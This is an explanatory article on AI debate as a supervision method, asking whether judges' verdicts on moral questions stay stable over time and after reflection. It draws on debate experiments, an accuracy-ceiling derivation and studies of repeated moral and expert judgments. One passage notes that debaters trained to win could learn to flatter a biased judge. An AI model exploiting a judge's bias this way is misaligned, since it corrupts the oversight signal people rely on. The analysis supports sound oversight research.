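# Verdict stability over time and after reflection in AI debate judging

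## AI debate and verdicts on questions without an answer key

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, either a person or another language model, picks a side. Researchers study it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. When the question has a known answer, anyone can check the judge's decision, or verdict, against it. Moral and policy questions have no such answer, so one proposal is to check whether the judge still holds the verdict some weeks later, or after reading and thinking more. This test requires some care because people sometimes change an answer for no particular reason or keep one for bad reasons.

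### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the procedure while working at the AI company OpenAI. They started from a limit of ordinary training. Developers often train a model on human ratings of its behavior, which works only as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. For harder tasks they suggested a game:

1. Two debaters receive the same question.
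2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss.

Developers then use the verdict as a training signal, rewarding the winner so that the model becomes more likely to repeat the moves that won. The model can train against copies of itself, as Go programs do. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected developers to train another model to predict the human judge's decisions and use it to judge most debates. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate. A systematic fault in the verdicts therefore also affects the answers the model later gives outside debates.

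Debate is intended for judges who are weaker than the debaters. The hope that such judges can still reach correct verdicts rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." An amateur Go player, for example, could not find the best move in a professional game but can count the score when it is over. Irving and colleagues made the comparison more exact with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. They replaced the judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. Such a judge can solve the problems in the class P alone, those in NP by checking a single proposed answer, and those in PSPACE by judging a perfectly played debate. PSPACE contains both P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it is far larger. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited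 computing power and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. The three researchers list the error-free judge among the things that better theory should relax.

Suppose a city council is considering a weekday charge for driving in the center, and the judge is a council member with no training in transport. The first debater supports the charge because traffic would thin out and the buses would run on time. The council member is inclined to agree. The second debater opposes it because it would fall on hospital cleaners who start work at six, before the first bus. The council member then leans the other way. The first debater cites a clause in the draft scheme that exempts journeys before seven. The second replies that the exemption covers the drive in but not the drive home at two in the afternoon, which the council member can confirm by reading one paragraph of the draft. If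 the first debater has no answer, the second wins and receives the reward.

The council member has seen only one path through a large tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues think that is enough if both debaters play well, since a debater who knew of a better argument would have made it. In their account, the exchange ends when one side no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

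### Why accuracy cannot be the score

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the right answers, so it can be computed only when those answers are known, as they have been in most debate experiments. In the first, Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as judge. Shown six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Later experiments used written text and human judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues reported that judges of debates between people were 84% accurate, against 74% when the judges heard from a single advisor. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues reported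 88% accuracy for human judges of AI debaters on reading comprehension questions.

There is no answer key for the congestion charge. Parts of the question do have checkable answers, such as how many cleaners drive to work. But the council member must also decide whether faster buses for many passengers justify a cost to a few hundred people on low pay, and that answer cannot be looked up. An experimenter could use the view of the majority or of a panel of ethicists as the key. The score would then measure agreement with that view, and a debate that led the judge to a better one would count as a failure. Even if moral questions have right answers, there is no list of them to score against. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) add in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that on subjective questions the debaters have no access to the truth either,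 whereas in most earlier experiments they knew something that the judge did not.

Irving and colleagues thought a reader might well accept debate for telling cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions, and they asked, "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" They were particularly worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate*, also lists among the possible failures that human judges may simply believe what they want to believe. An experimenter can catch this bias when there is an answer key, because biased judges will get certain questions wrong. Without a key, the experimenter can't tell whether a verdict that matches the judge's prior belief came from that belief or from the arguments.

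Without an answer key, researchers look for other signs of quality. They can check whether different judges agree, or whether the verdict flips when the debaters swap speaking order. Irving and colleagues suggested asking for the judge's opinion after successive statements. If every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of the debate, the method is not working.

Asking the judge again later extends that check past the end of the debate. The result matters to the procedure itself, because a debate should end when no further statement would change the judge's mind. If the council member reverses her verdict after reading two more articles, the debate probably had not reached that point, unless the articles contained something that neither debater could have known.

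### Two kinds of stability

Retest stability is how often judges give the same verdict when researchers ask them again with nothing new to consider. Reflective stability is how often judges keep their verdict after further reading, thought or discussion. Both are measured across many judges or many questions.

Say the council member decides against the charge on March 1, with a confidence of 70 out of 100. On March 15 a researcher asks her the same question in the same words, without showing her anything. She is still against, at 65, so her verdict counts as unchanged in measuring retest stability. The researcher then gives her the full traffic forecast, the complete draft scheme and a letter from the cleaners' union, which would accept the charge if the city used the money for a night bus. She spends an hour on them and comes out in favor, so her verdict was not stable after reflection.

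Suppose 40 judges go through the same steps. Before the reading, 34 of them repeat their original verdict, so retest stability is 85%. After the reading, 26 still hold their original verdict, so reflective stability is 65%. Six judges changed their verdicts before reading anything, so the researcher cannot attribute all 14 of the final changes to the documents. She would not have known this if she had asked the judges again only after the reading.

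A judge can score perfectly on the retest by remembering her old answer and repeating it, so the score is little evidence of whether she would keep her verdict after hearing a new argument. Reflective stability is a stricter standard, closer to what philosophers call a considered judgment, which is made with adequate information and time and without distorting pressure.

### What debate experiments record

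Studies usually record a judge's verdict twice in one sitting, just before and just after the debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, give the most detailed account of how judges with different prior beliefs respond. They used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Each judge marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then argued opposite sides over three rounds, and the judge could question either. Afterwards the judge marked the claim and rated their confidence again, and explained the decision in writing. A session took about eleven minutes.

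Rahman and colleagues selected 68 judges from 650 people surveyed. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. For comparison, the judges also did consultancy sessions, in which a single AI advisor argues for one answer, which is correct about half the time. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

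| Judges and format | Correct before | Correct after | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 24.1% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 38.3% |
| Skeptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 28.2% |
| Skeptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 34.8% |

Mainstream and skeptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. For mainstream judges, the final gap between debate and consultancy was 15.2 points, much of it because consultancy harmed their accuracy. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. For skeptical judges, the gap was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate, though they were still overconfident. In the published version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues add human judges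 on climate claims and again find debate ahead. Across the two topics, its advantage ranged from 4 to 10%.

Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first and then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully. Both the debate judges' earlier practice and their selection weaken the comparison between the two formats. Accuracy before the sessions was nearly the same in both, which is somewhat reassuring, but thoughtful judges may still learn more from an argument.

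For questions of value, only the last column of the table would be available, since the other two need an answer key. That column is hard to interpret alone. The judge switched sides in roughly a quarter of the debate sessions, but no group of judges answered twice with nothing in between, so some of those reversals might have happened without any debate. It is also unknown how many lasted until the next day.

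Carro and colleagues used 300 subjective questions with no answer key, mostly moral dilemmas along with some contested matters of opinion. They asked four language models each question five times and treated each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its stance, leaving 145. Their definition of a belief therefore included a kind of retest stability. The four models debated each other, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. Since accuracy could not be measured, they reported which debater won. Debaters won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed, and when they spoke in turn, the judge favored the second speaker.

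Carro and colleagues also counted how often the judge chose the same side of a question when different models argued it. The agreement was 77.7% in consultancy, 85.9% in debates where the debaters spoke in turn and 84.5% where they spoke simultaneously. If these figures give the share of judgments that fell on the more frequent side, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 64%, 61% and 58% respectively, because the more frequent side always has at least half. The judge still scored well above that. Carro and colleagues suspect that its prior beliefs account for much of the agreement, in which case the verdicts were steady partly because the arguments made little difference. One side of many questions may also be easier to defend, as they note for the less ambiguous dilemmas, and their data do not separate the two explanations. They had no human judges, which they list as a limitation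 and leave to future work.

Neither experiment tested whether judges kept their verdicts over time. Carro and colleagues repeated their questions, but with a new debate each time and no reported delay. Most of Rahman and colleagues' judges returned for a second phase, but the paper does not describe any judge reconsidering a claim from an earlier session. A smaller or less visible study may have tested this, but there is no established result on whether people who judge an AI debate hold the same verdict days or weeks later. Most of the evidence has to come from related settings, such as surveys that ask the same people the same question several times, or persuasion experiments with a follow-up. In most of these, people answered a survey or heard one side of a case rather than choosing a winner between two AI systems trained to win.

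## What a stable verdict can and cannot show

Judges who reverse their verdicts without seeing anything new must be wrong some of the time, so their reversal rate sets an upper limit on their accuracy. Consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge who never changes a verdict may be always right or always wrong.

### Why a reversal counts against a verdict

Suppose the council member opposes the congestion charge on March 1 and supports it on March 15, having learned nothing in between. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) argue that when a person judges the same act in two contradictory ways, and nothing about the situation has changed, one of the judgments must be wrong. Unless the council member can tell which, she has little reason to trust either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this to a disagreement between two equally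 competent people, which many philosophers regard as a reason for each to be less sure. The comparison fits because she has little reason to think she was less competent on one date than on the other. She could reasonably discount a verdict if she knew that something had distorted it, for example if she had opened a parking fine an hour before the first one.

The argument that trustworthy verdicts must be stable applies only to changes without a reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong expect people to object when someone calls capital punishment immoral one day and not immoral the next, though nobody criticizes a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. If the person judging capital punishment had heard a good counterargument in between, philosophers would probably welcome the change. So the argument supports requiring retest stability, but it gives no reason to prefer a judge who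 keeps her verdict after reading the traffic forecast to one who changes it.

### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that moral reasoning should start from considered judgments, and in 1971 he set out the conditions for making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a person needs the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. The council member, for example, should know enough about the scheme, should not be frightened or upset, and should have no financial stake in the outcome, such as a parking garage in the center. Rawls also discarded judgments that people make hesitantly. Encyclopedia.com's entry, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, lists judgments that are not stable over time among those to discard.

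The person then looks for general principles that fit the remaining judgments, and revises the principles or the judgments until they agree. The council member might hold that people who cause congestion should pay for it, and also that a city should not charge workers for a journey they cannot make at any other hour. These views conflict in the case of the hospital cleaners. She could limit the principle to drivers who have an alternative, or decide that the charge is acceptable once a night bus exists. In the wide version of the method, which Rawls endorsed, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as economics. She may give up any of her initial judgments. When her principles and judgments agree, she has reached reflective equilibrium, though Rawls doubted that anyone could work through every principle and argument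 that the ideal requires.

The meaning of a changed verdict therefore depends on when the change happens. A judgment that changes without cause is a poor starting point for reflection. Once the council member begins to reflect, some changes are a good sign. By the end of reflection, her judgments should hold because they fit everything else she accepts. A researcher who gives her some documents and an hour to read them observes her partway through this process, and does not know whether another hour would reverse the verdict again.

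Discarding unsteady judgments can also mean losing good ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who sees some appeal in equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. If he discards every hesitant judgment, he loses the ones that might have corrected the rest. The same could happen to a prejudiced debate judge. Suppose a good argument persuades her to give a better verdict, but she holds it less firmly than her prejudice and returns to her original verdict two weeks later. A researcher who kept only her steadiest judgments would keep the prejudiced verdict and discard the better one.

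Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, apply the idea to AI. They expect people to answer some questions about their values badly because they are biased, lack knowledge or cannot think for long enough. Developers could instead define the aligned answer as the one a person would give if she had all the knowledge in the world, had learned to avoid her own biases and could think for as long as she liked. Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium, though Rawls used the term more strictly, for a fit between judgments and principles. They present debate as an attempt to approximate this answer, since the debaters can supply arguments that the judge could not have found herself. If that answer is the target, a verdict that the judge would drop after a week of good reading has probably missed it, which is the best reason for measuring reflective stability.

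Irving and Askell think it unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people, and they expect individuals and cultures to disagree even in reflective equilibrium. They suggest that researchers might identify good judges by comparing their verdicts with those of people who have had more time to think. But they add that researchers need questions with known answers to test whether any such filter works.

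### The ceiling on accuracy

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a judge answers 100 questions twice, and each question has two sides, one of them right. If she changes her verdict on 14 questions, she was wrong once on each of them, which makes at least 14 errors in 200 verdicts. Her accuracy over both rounds is therefore at most 93%. In general, if R is the share of questions on which her two verdicts agree, her accuracy is at most (1 + R)/2, whatever caused the changes.

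A slightly lower limit follows if the two verdicts are independent, meaning that she approaches the question afresh each time. Let p be the probability that she picks side A on any one occasion. She picks A twice with probability p² and B twice with probability (1 − p)², so her verdicts agree with probability

R = p² + (1 − p)².

*How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) uses an equivalent expression, 2P(1 − P), for the chance that an expert who judges a case twice gives two different answers.

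To get from agreement to accuracy, let d be the distance between p and one half. The judge picks her usual side with probability ½ + d and the other side with probability ½ − d. Then

R = (½ + d)² + (½ − d)² = ½ + 2d², which gives d = √(2R − 1)/2.

She does best when her usual side is the right one. Her accuracy is then ½ + d, so it can never exceed

(1 + √(2R − 1))/2.

That limit is for one question, but in a real test the judge is steadier on some questions than on others, and the researcher knows only the average agreement. The limit still holds when R is that average. The best possible accuracy over all the questions is ½ plus the average of d, and average agreement is ½ plus twice the average of d². The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the average of d is at most √(2R − 1)/2.

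For example, suppose R is 1 on half the questions and 0.60 on the other half, for an average of 0.80. The limits for the two halves are 100% and 72.4%, which average 86.2%. Applying the formula to the average R of 0.80 gives 88.7%, which overstates the limit. The same reasoning applies to averages over many judges.

| Average agreement (R) | Highest possible accuracy | Lowest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
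| 0.50 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.60 | 72.4% | 27.6% |
| 0.70 | 81.6% | 18.4% |
| 0.80 | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| 0.86 | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0% |

A judge can reach the 92.4% ceiling only if she is equally inconsistent on every question. If she instead tosses a coin on 28% of the questions and always gives the same verdict on the rest, R is still 0.86, but her best possible accuracy is 86%. No mixture lowers her best possible accuracy below R, because d is at most ½ and so 2d² is never larger than d. An agreement of 0.86 therefore puts her best possible accuracy between 86% and 92.4%.

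The calculation assumes that each question has two possible answers and that the same one is right on both occasions. Researchers don't need to know which one, so they can compute the ceiling for moral questions without an answer key. The calculation also assumes that the judge's probabilities stay the same and that the first verdict does not influence the second. Memory usually breaks the last assumption, because a judge who recalls her first answer and repeats it raises R. The computed ceiling is then too high, which makes it less informative but still a valid limit.

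The formula is even less reliable when a judge learns something between rounds. Suppose she is wrong on 30 of 100 questions, reads the relevant documents and corrects all 30. Her two sets of verdicts agree on 70% of the questions, so the formula caps her accuracy at 81.6%, but her second set is entirely correct. The formula therefore should not be applied to reflective stability. The cruder limit of (1 + R)/2 still holds because it applies to the average accuracy of the two rounds, which here is exactly 85%.

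The ceiling applies only to single verdicts, and combining several can exceed it. A judge who picks the right side 80% of the time on every question has an R of 0.68 and a ceiling of 80%. If she answers each question three times and the researcher takes the majority verdict, that verdict is right 89.6% of the time.

### Why there is no useful floor

The last column of the table covers a judge whose usual side is always wrong. As agreement rises, the highest possible accuracy rises and the lowest possible accuracy falls by the same amount. A judge who tosses coins can expect to be right half the time, while a judge who never changes her mind could have any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

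A judge with a constant bias can be both stable and wrong. Suppose the council member opposes anything that raises costs for drivers. She will vote against the charge in March and again in April, so her retest stability will be perfect. Asking her again cannot expose the bias, because it determines both verdicts. The same is true of a language model that always favors the second speaker.

Irving and Askell worry that debate could strengthen a judge's bias. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust may reach better verdicts when a debater points the bias out. But if she welcomes statements that support her bias, debaters trained to win will learn to make them. Her verdicts could then become more stable but less accurate during training.

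### Judgments with known answers

Fingerprint examination allows a direct test of whether stable judgments tend to be right in practice, because researchers can use prints whose source they know. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports a study in which 72 examiners each judged 25 pairs of prints that they had also judged about seven months earlier. Nobody told them that they had seen the pairs before. Each pair combined a print of the kind police find at crime scenes with a reference print from a known person, and the examiner could declare a match, exclude the finger or reach no conclusion.

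| First decision | Repeated at the retest |
|---|---|
| Correct match | 236 of 265 (89.1%) |
| Correct exclusion | 426 of 470 (90.6%) |
| False match | 0 of 4 |
| False exclusion | 68 of 226 (30.1%) |

Correct decisions were about three times as likely to recur as false exclusions, as one would expect if most errors were slips. An examiner who gets a pair right nine times out of ten will repeat a correct decision on it 90% of the time and an error 10% of the time. But some errors had a more lasting cause. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have reproduced only 19% of the false exclusions, while examiners repeated 30% of their own. They attribute much of the gap to a minority of examiners who made this error often.

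A repeated exclusion was therefore more trustworthy than a single one. Examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared in the first test. Keeping only the exclusions that an examiner repeated would have lowered this to about 2.7%, or 1.7% with a second examiner doing the check. Examiners were no more accurate in the second round, however. Of the 226 false exclusions, only 47 became correct matches, while 97 became inconclusive. Examiners also made new false exclusions, and the overall false exclusion rate did not change significantly.

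This case is more favorable than a debate about a congestion charge, partly because the examiners were mostly right the first time. Examiners who have seen a hundred smudged prints will also probably not remember one of them seven months later, whereas a judge may well remember which side she took on a moral question.

The second condition matters a great deal. Litvinova and colleagues analyzed two sets of medical images that doctors had judged twice, several months apart. In one, 102 radiologists decided whether mammograms warranted further tests. In the other, 13 radiologists and chiropractors looked for serious abnormalities in X-rays of the lower spine.

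| Images | Changed decisions | Ceiling from the formula | Accuracy, first and second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 21% | 88.1% | 72%, 68% |
| Spine X-rays | 13% | 93.0% | 86%, 91% |

The rates of changed decisions and the accuracies are medians across doctors, so the comparison with the ceiling is rough. Both groups' accuracy was below the ceiling, and the group that changed fewer decisions was more accurate, but two groups doing different tasks can't establish a trend. For the mammograms, accuracy was at least 16 points below the ceiling set by the rate of changed decisions.

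The same data show how easily a judge can be stable. Of the 300 spine X-rays, 250 were normal. A doctor who called every one of the 300 normal would have been perfectly stable on retest and 83% accurate, but would have missed every patient who needed a hospital. All the mammograms that radiologists saw twice came from women without cancer, so a radiologist who never asked for further tests would have scored 100% on both measures.

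Litvinova and colleagues also found that the more doctors disagreed with one another about an image, the more often an individual doctor reversed his or her own decision. Even when most doctors misread a mammogram, individuals repeated the mistake more consistently the larger the mistaken majority was. The spine X-rays included few such cases, and the evidence there is weaker. When a doctor gave two conflicting diagnoses, the one the doctor was more confident in was a better choice than one picked at random.

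*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) offers an explanation of why people repeat their answers. In this model, a person facing a question with two possible answers calls several considerations to mind and picks the answer that most of them favor. Her confidence depends on how much the considerations agree. When she sees the question again, she draws a new sample from the same pool of considerations. If 80% of the pool favors one answer and she draws seven considerations each time, she will choose that answer about 97% of the time, whether or not it is right. People with similar experience share much of the pool, so the answers one person repeats tend to be the ones other people give.

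In one of Koriat's studies, participants answered the same general-knowledge questions in two sessions. When a person repeated an answer, an average of 60% of the other participants had given it too. When a person changed an answer, only 50% had given the original one. Participants repeated 95% of the answers in which they had been more confident than usual and 74% of the rest.

Popular answers to general-knowledge questions are usually correct, so Koriat included questions that most people get wrong. On those, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments* (Koriat, 2011) reports the same pattern when people judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. Participants saw each pair five times, and those who chose the wrong line most of the time were more confident when they chose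 it than when they chose the right one. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports that the pattern had appeared consistently across 16 experiments.

A judge's confidence is therefore not an independent check on a stable verdict. On one set of 36 general-knowledge questions, people's confidence was 12.4 points higher than their accuracy but 12.8 points lower than the rate at which they repeated their answers. Koriat concludes that confidence tracks how reliably a person favors an answer, although the person takes it as a sign that the answer is correct. If the council member is 95% sure on both March 1 and March 15, the researcher mainly learns that the same considerations keep occurring to the council member.

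The pattern extends to questions without an answer key. Koriat and Adiv (2012) had participants accept or reject statements of social belief six times. One statement was that a supreme being controls the universe. People were more confident when they gave their own more frequent answer, and also when they gave the answer most others gave. This is a little surprising, since people have lasting differences on such matters and may not draw on the same considerations. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* (2020) attributes the pattern in general knowledge and perception to shared considerations, and examines what happens in areas such as personality, where sharing is less plausible. For moral verdicts, the concern is that stability may partly measure how conventional a verdict is.

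Stability is evidence of accuracy when judges get most questions of that kind right. Researchers could establish this for the fingerprint examiners because they knew whose prints had been used. There is no agreed way to establish it for contested moral questions.

### If there is no right answer

The council member might say that people can only be for or against the congestion charge, not right or wrong about it. How much of the argument still holds depends on what she substitutes for a right answer.

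Irving and Askell offer one possibility, that the best verdict is the one the judge would reach after full reflection. The ceiling then works as before, with that verdict as the target, provided each question has only one such verdict, which may not be the case. Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that the same person can reach different reflective equilibria at different times, or fit her principles and judgments together in more than one way. Rawls accepted that there might be no unique equilibrium even for one person. He called the method "a kind of psychology" and said that it did not presuppose objective moral truths. Where both sides of a question would survive reflection, switching between them is not an error, so neither Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's argument nor the ceiling applies.

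Quality could also refer to whether the judge was informed, calm and disinterested when she reached the verdict, and whether she considered both sides. Stability is only an indirect sign of these things, and a researcher can often check them more directly by testing what the judge understood and asking whether she has a stake in the outcome.

A more modest standard is whether a single verdict matches the judge's own usual view. This standard doesn't require a moral truth, and the formula applies to it exactly, since ½ + d is the probability that she picks her usual side, whether or not that side is right. With an average agreement of 0.86, between 86% and 92.4% of single verdicts match the judge's usual one, again assuming independent occasions. Ulery and colleagues reason similarly about part of their data. No reference answer exists for whether a smudged print contains enough detail to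 declare a match, so they use repeatability and agreement between examiners as a substitute.

The objection about constant bias changes more when there is no right answer, because a researcher can't call a verdict biased for being wrong. She can still show that it depends on something the judge considers irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. If the council member reverses her verdict when the debaters swap places, she has failed by her own standards. A retest that keeps the same order would miss this, so the researcher has to vary the order. The council member's hostility to charges on drivers is harder to deal with. If she still endorses it after reflection, there may be no way to tell whether it is a bias or one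 of her values.

Unstable verdicts cause a practical problem because developers use verdicts to train the debaters. If a judge would have picked the other side a week later, the reward went to one debater largely by chance. Irving and Askell suggest that when a question turns on disagreement between people, an AI system can leave it to further human deliberation. A developer could likewise withhold the reward on questions where judges change their own verdicts. This would remove some of the noise from training, but the remaining verdicts would still reflect the judges' consistent biases.

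## How often people change a verdict when nothing new has happened

The number of questions a developer would have to set aside depends on how often judges reverse a verdict when they have learned nothing new. Psychologists have estimated this rate by asking people the same moral question several times, days apart, with no debate or new documents in between. On hard questions, two answers from the same person differ between one time in seven and one time in five. These figures are only a first guess at the rate for debate verdicts.

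### One week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used six dilemmas in which saving five people means that one other person dies. In one, a man on a pier can make noises that draw a shark away from five swimmers and toward another swimmer. In another, a surgeon can kill a patient during a routine operation and give the organs to five people who will die without them. Participants rated each act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning neither. Six to eight days later, they rated the same acts again in the same order, but the characters had new names so that fewer people would recognize the stories. The researchers recruited 461 people online, most of them British, and 288 completed both waves and passed the attention checks.

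Between the two waves, 49% of the ratings moved, by about two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint. These reversals averaged 3.6 points on a scale that spans six, so most were more than small shifts around the middle. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint. A debate judge can't choose a midpoint, so the relevant rate for debate is the share of reversals among ratings that took a side both times. At most 89% of ratings did, so that rate is about 16% or more.

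The surgeon's case had the fewest reversals (8%), and a case in which someone can redirect poisonous gas from five workers to one had the most (20%). Across the six dilemmas, 46% of participants reversed no ratings, 33% reversed one and 16% reversed two. The remaining 5% or so accounted for only about a fifth of all reversals, so most reversals would remain even if a researcher removed the most erratic participants.

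Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also report a correlation of 0.66 between the two waves. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first ratings predicted the second perfectly, and 0 that they didn't help predict them at all. Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had found the same correlation among 122 adults who answered five such dilemmas yes or no twice, at least eight days apart. Helzer and colleagues concluded that people's moral judgments are robustly consistent, whereas Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong think the instability may be a serious problem for moral philosophy.

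The two correlations measure different things, though. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's answers over the five dilemmas before comparing the sessions. Someone who would divert the shark but not the gas in one session, and the gas but not the shark in the next, has the same average both times despite two reversals. The average is a reasonable measure of whether a person generally favors saving the greater number, but it is the wrong measure for a developer who rewards debaters on single verdicts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong calculated a correlation for each dilemma and then averaged them, which is closer to what the developer needs, and the count of reversals is closer still.

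Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found no sign that judgments about killing one to save five are unusually unstable, even though these dilemmas are meant to be difficult. They compared the correlation for their dilemmas with those for other moral questionnaires, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. Rehren's master's thesis on the same experiment, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), adds a comparison over longer periods. It reanalyzes a survey in which 127 people rated general moral statements, for example that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Depending on the topic, 10 to 15% of ratings changed sides over one year and 13 to 20% over two and a half years. The one-year rate is about the same as the one-week rate for the dilemmas. This comparison is loose because the people and the questions were different, but it suggests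 that much of the instability appears within days rather than through a slow change of opinion.

### Whether people had reasons

Some participants could have thought about the shark during the week and changed their minds for a good reason. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for this in a third wave, six to eight days after the second, with 241 of the same people. This time 12% of the ratings crossed the midpoint.

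Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong first checked whether the changes lasted, as one would expect if a person had found a good argument. Participants who had changed sides on a dilemma between the first two waves were more likely than others to change sides on it later, with odds 4.9 times as high in the published paper and 7.6 times as high in Rehren's thesis. They conclude that the changes did not generally persist, which slightly overstates the result. Because reversals were rare overall, odds ratios of this size imply that perhaps 30 to 45% of them were followed by another, so more than half of the new answers lasted at least one more week.

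If each answer were an independent random draw with fixed odds, half of the reversals would be undone at the next wave. A second analysis in Rehren's thesis, which relates the size and direction of the change in one week to the change in the other, supports the same conclusion. The slope is −0.39, where pure noise would give −0.5 and lasting changes would give 0. Most of the movement therefore looks like noise, but some of it lasted, either because people had changed their minds or because they remembered their latest answer.

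Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong then tested whether reflective people changed more. Participants filled in questionnaires on their openness to evidence against their own views and on how much they enjoy thinking. They also tried seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. None of the three scores predicted whether a rating would move. People who enjoyed thinking crossed the midpoint slightly more often, and people who did well on the puzzles slightly less often. This is weak evidence against reasoned change, because reflective people might change their minds more readily when they have a reason and less readily when they don't. The enjoyment questionnaire was also unreliable in this sample.

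Almost half of the participants (46.5%) said they had thought about or discussed at least one dilemma outside the study, and 16.2% of all participants said they had changed their mind as a result. This group made 16.7% of the rating changes between the first two waves and 18.8% of the reversals, hardly more than their share of the sample. Some of them had not changed any ratings. So even the changes these people made may have had little to do with the reasons they remembered.

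Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong do not rule out reasoned change, and they suggest a better test, which is to give people arguments against their own judgments between waves. They also warn that the instability might be measurement error. People's real moral judgments could be steady while the survey fails to capture them, perhaps because participants do not take an imaginary shark seriously. Mood, tiredness or the company people are in might also affect their answers. Which explanation is true matters a great deal to psychologists but less to a developer, who rewards a debater for the verdict the judge enters, whether or not it reflects what she really thinks.

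### Harder choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, a decision that hospitals actually face. The patients were fictional and differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and their weight. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, but the left and right patients and the order of the features were shuffled. For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated how often a participant chose the patient they usually chose, a figure that can range from 50 to 100%.

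The larger of the two studies had 52 participants with enough answers to analyze. People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on three easy pairs, where nearly everyone favored the same patient, and 86 to 88% of the time on three contested pairs. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. Accidental choices can't explain much of this variation, because participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

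Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Moral Change or Noise?* with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. They varied the difficulty of the pairs by changing how many features favored each patient, from seven against one in the easiest pairs to four against four in the hardest. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when a pair involved more tradeoffs.

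These departure rates indicate more instability than the 14% of ratings that crossed the midpoint in the dilemmas, although the figures look similar. A person who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give two different answers on 24% of pairs of occasions, because the unusual answer can come on either occasion. This rate is lower on average when some people are steadier than others. Allowing for the spread that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers to a contested pair would differ about a fifth of the time. Scores of this kind also overstate the stability of unsteady people when there are few repetitions. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would appear 66% stable on average, because whichever answer came up more often counts as the usual one.

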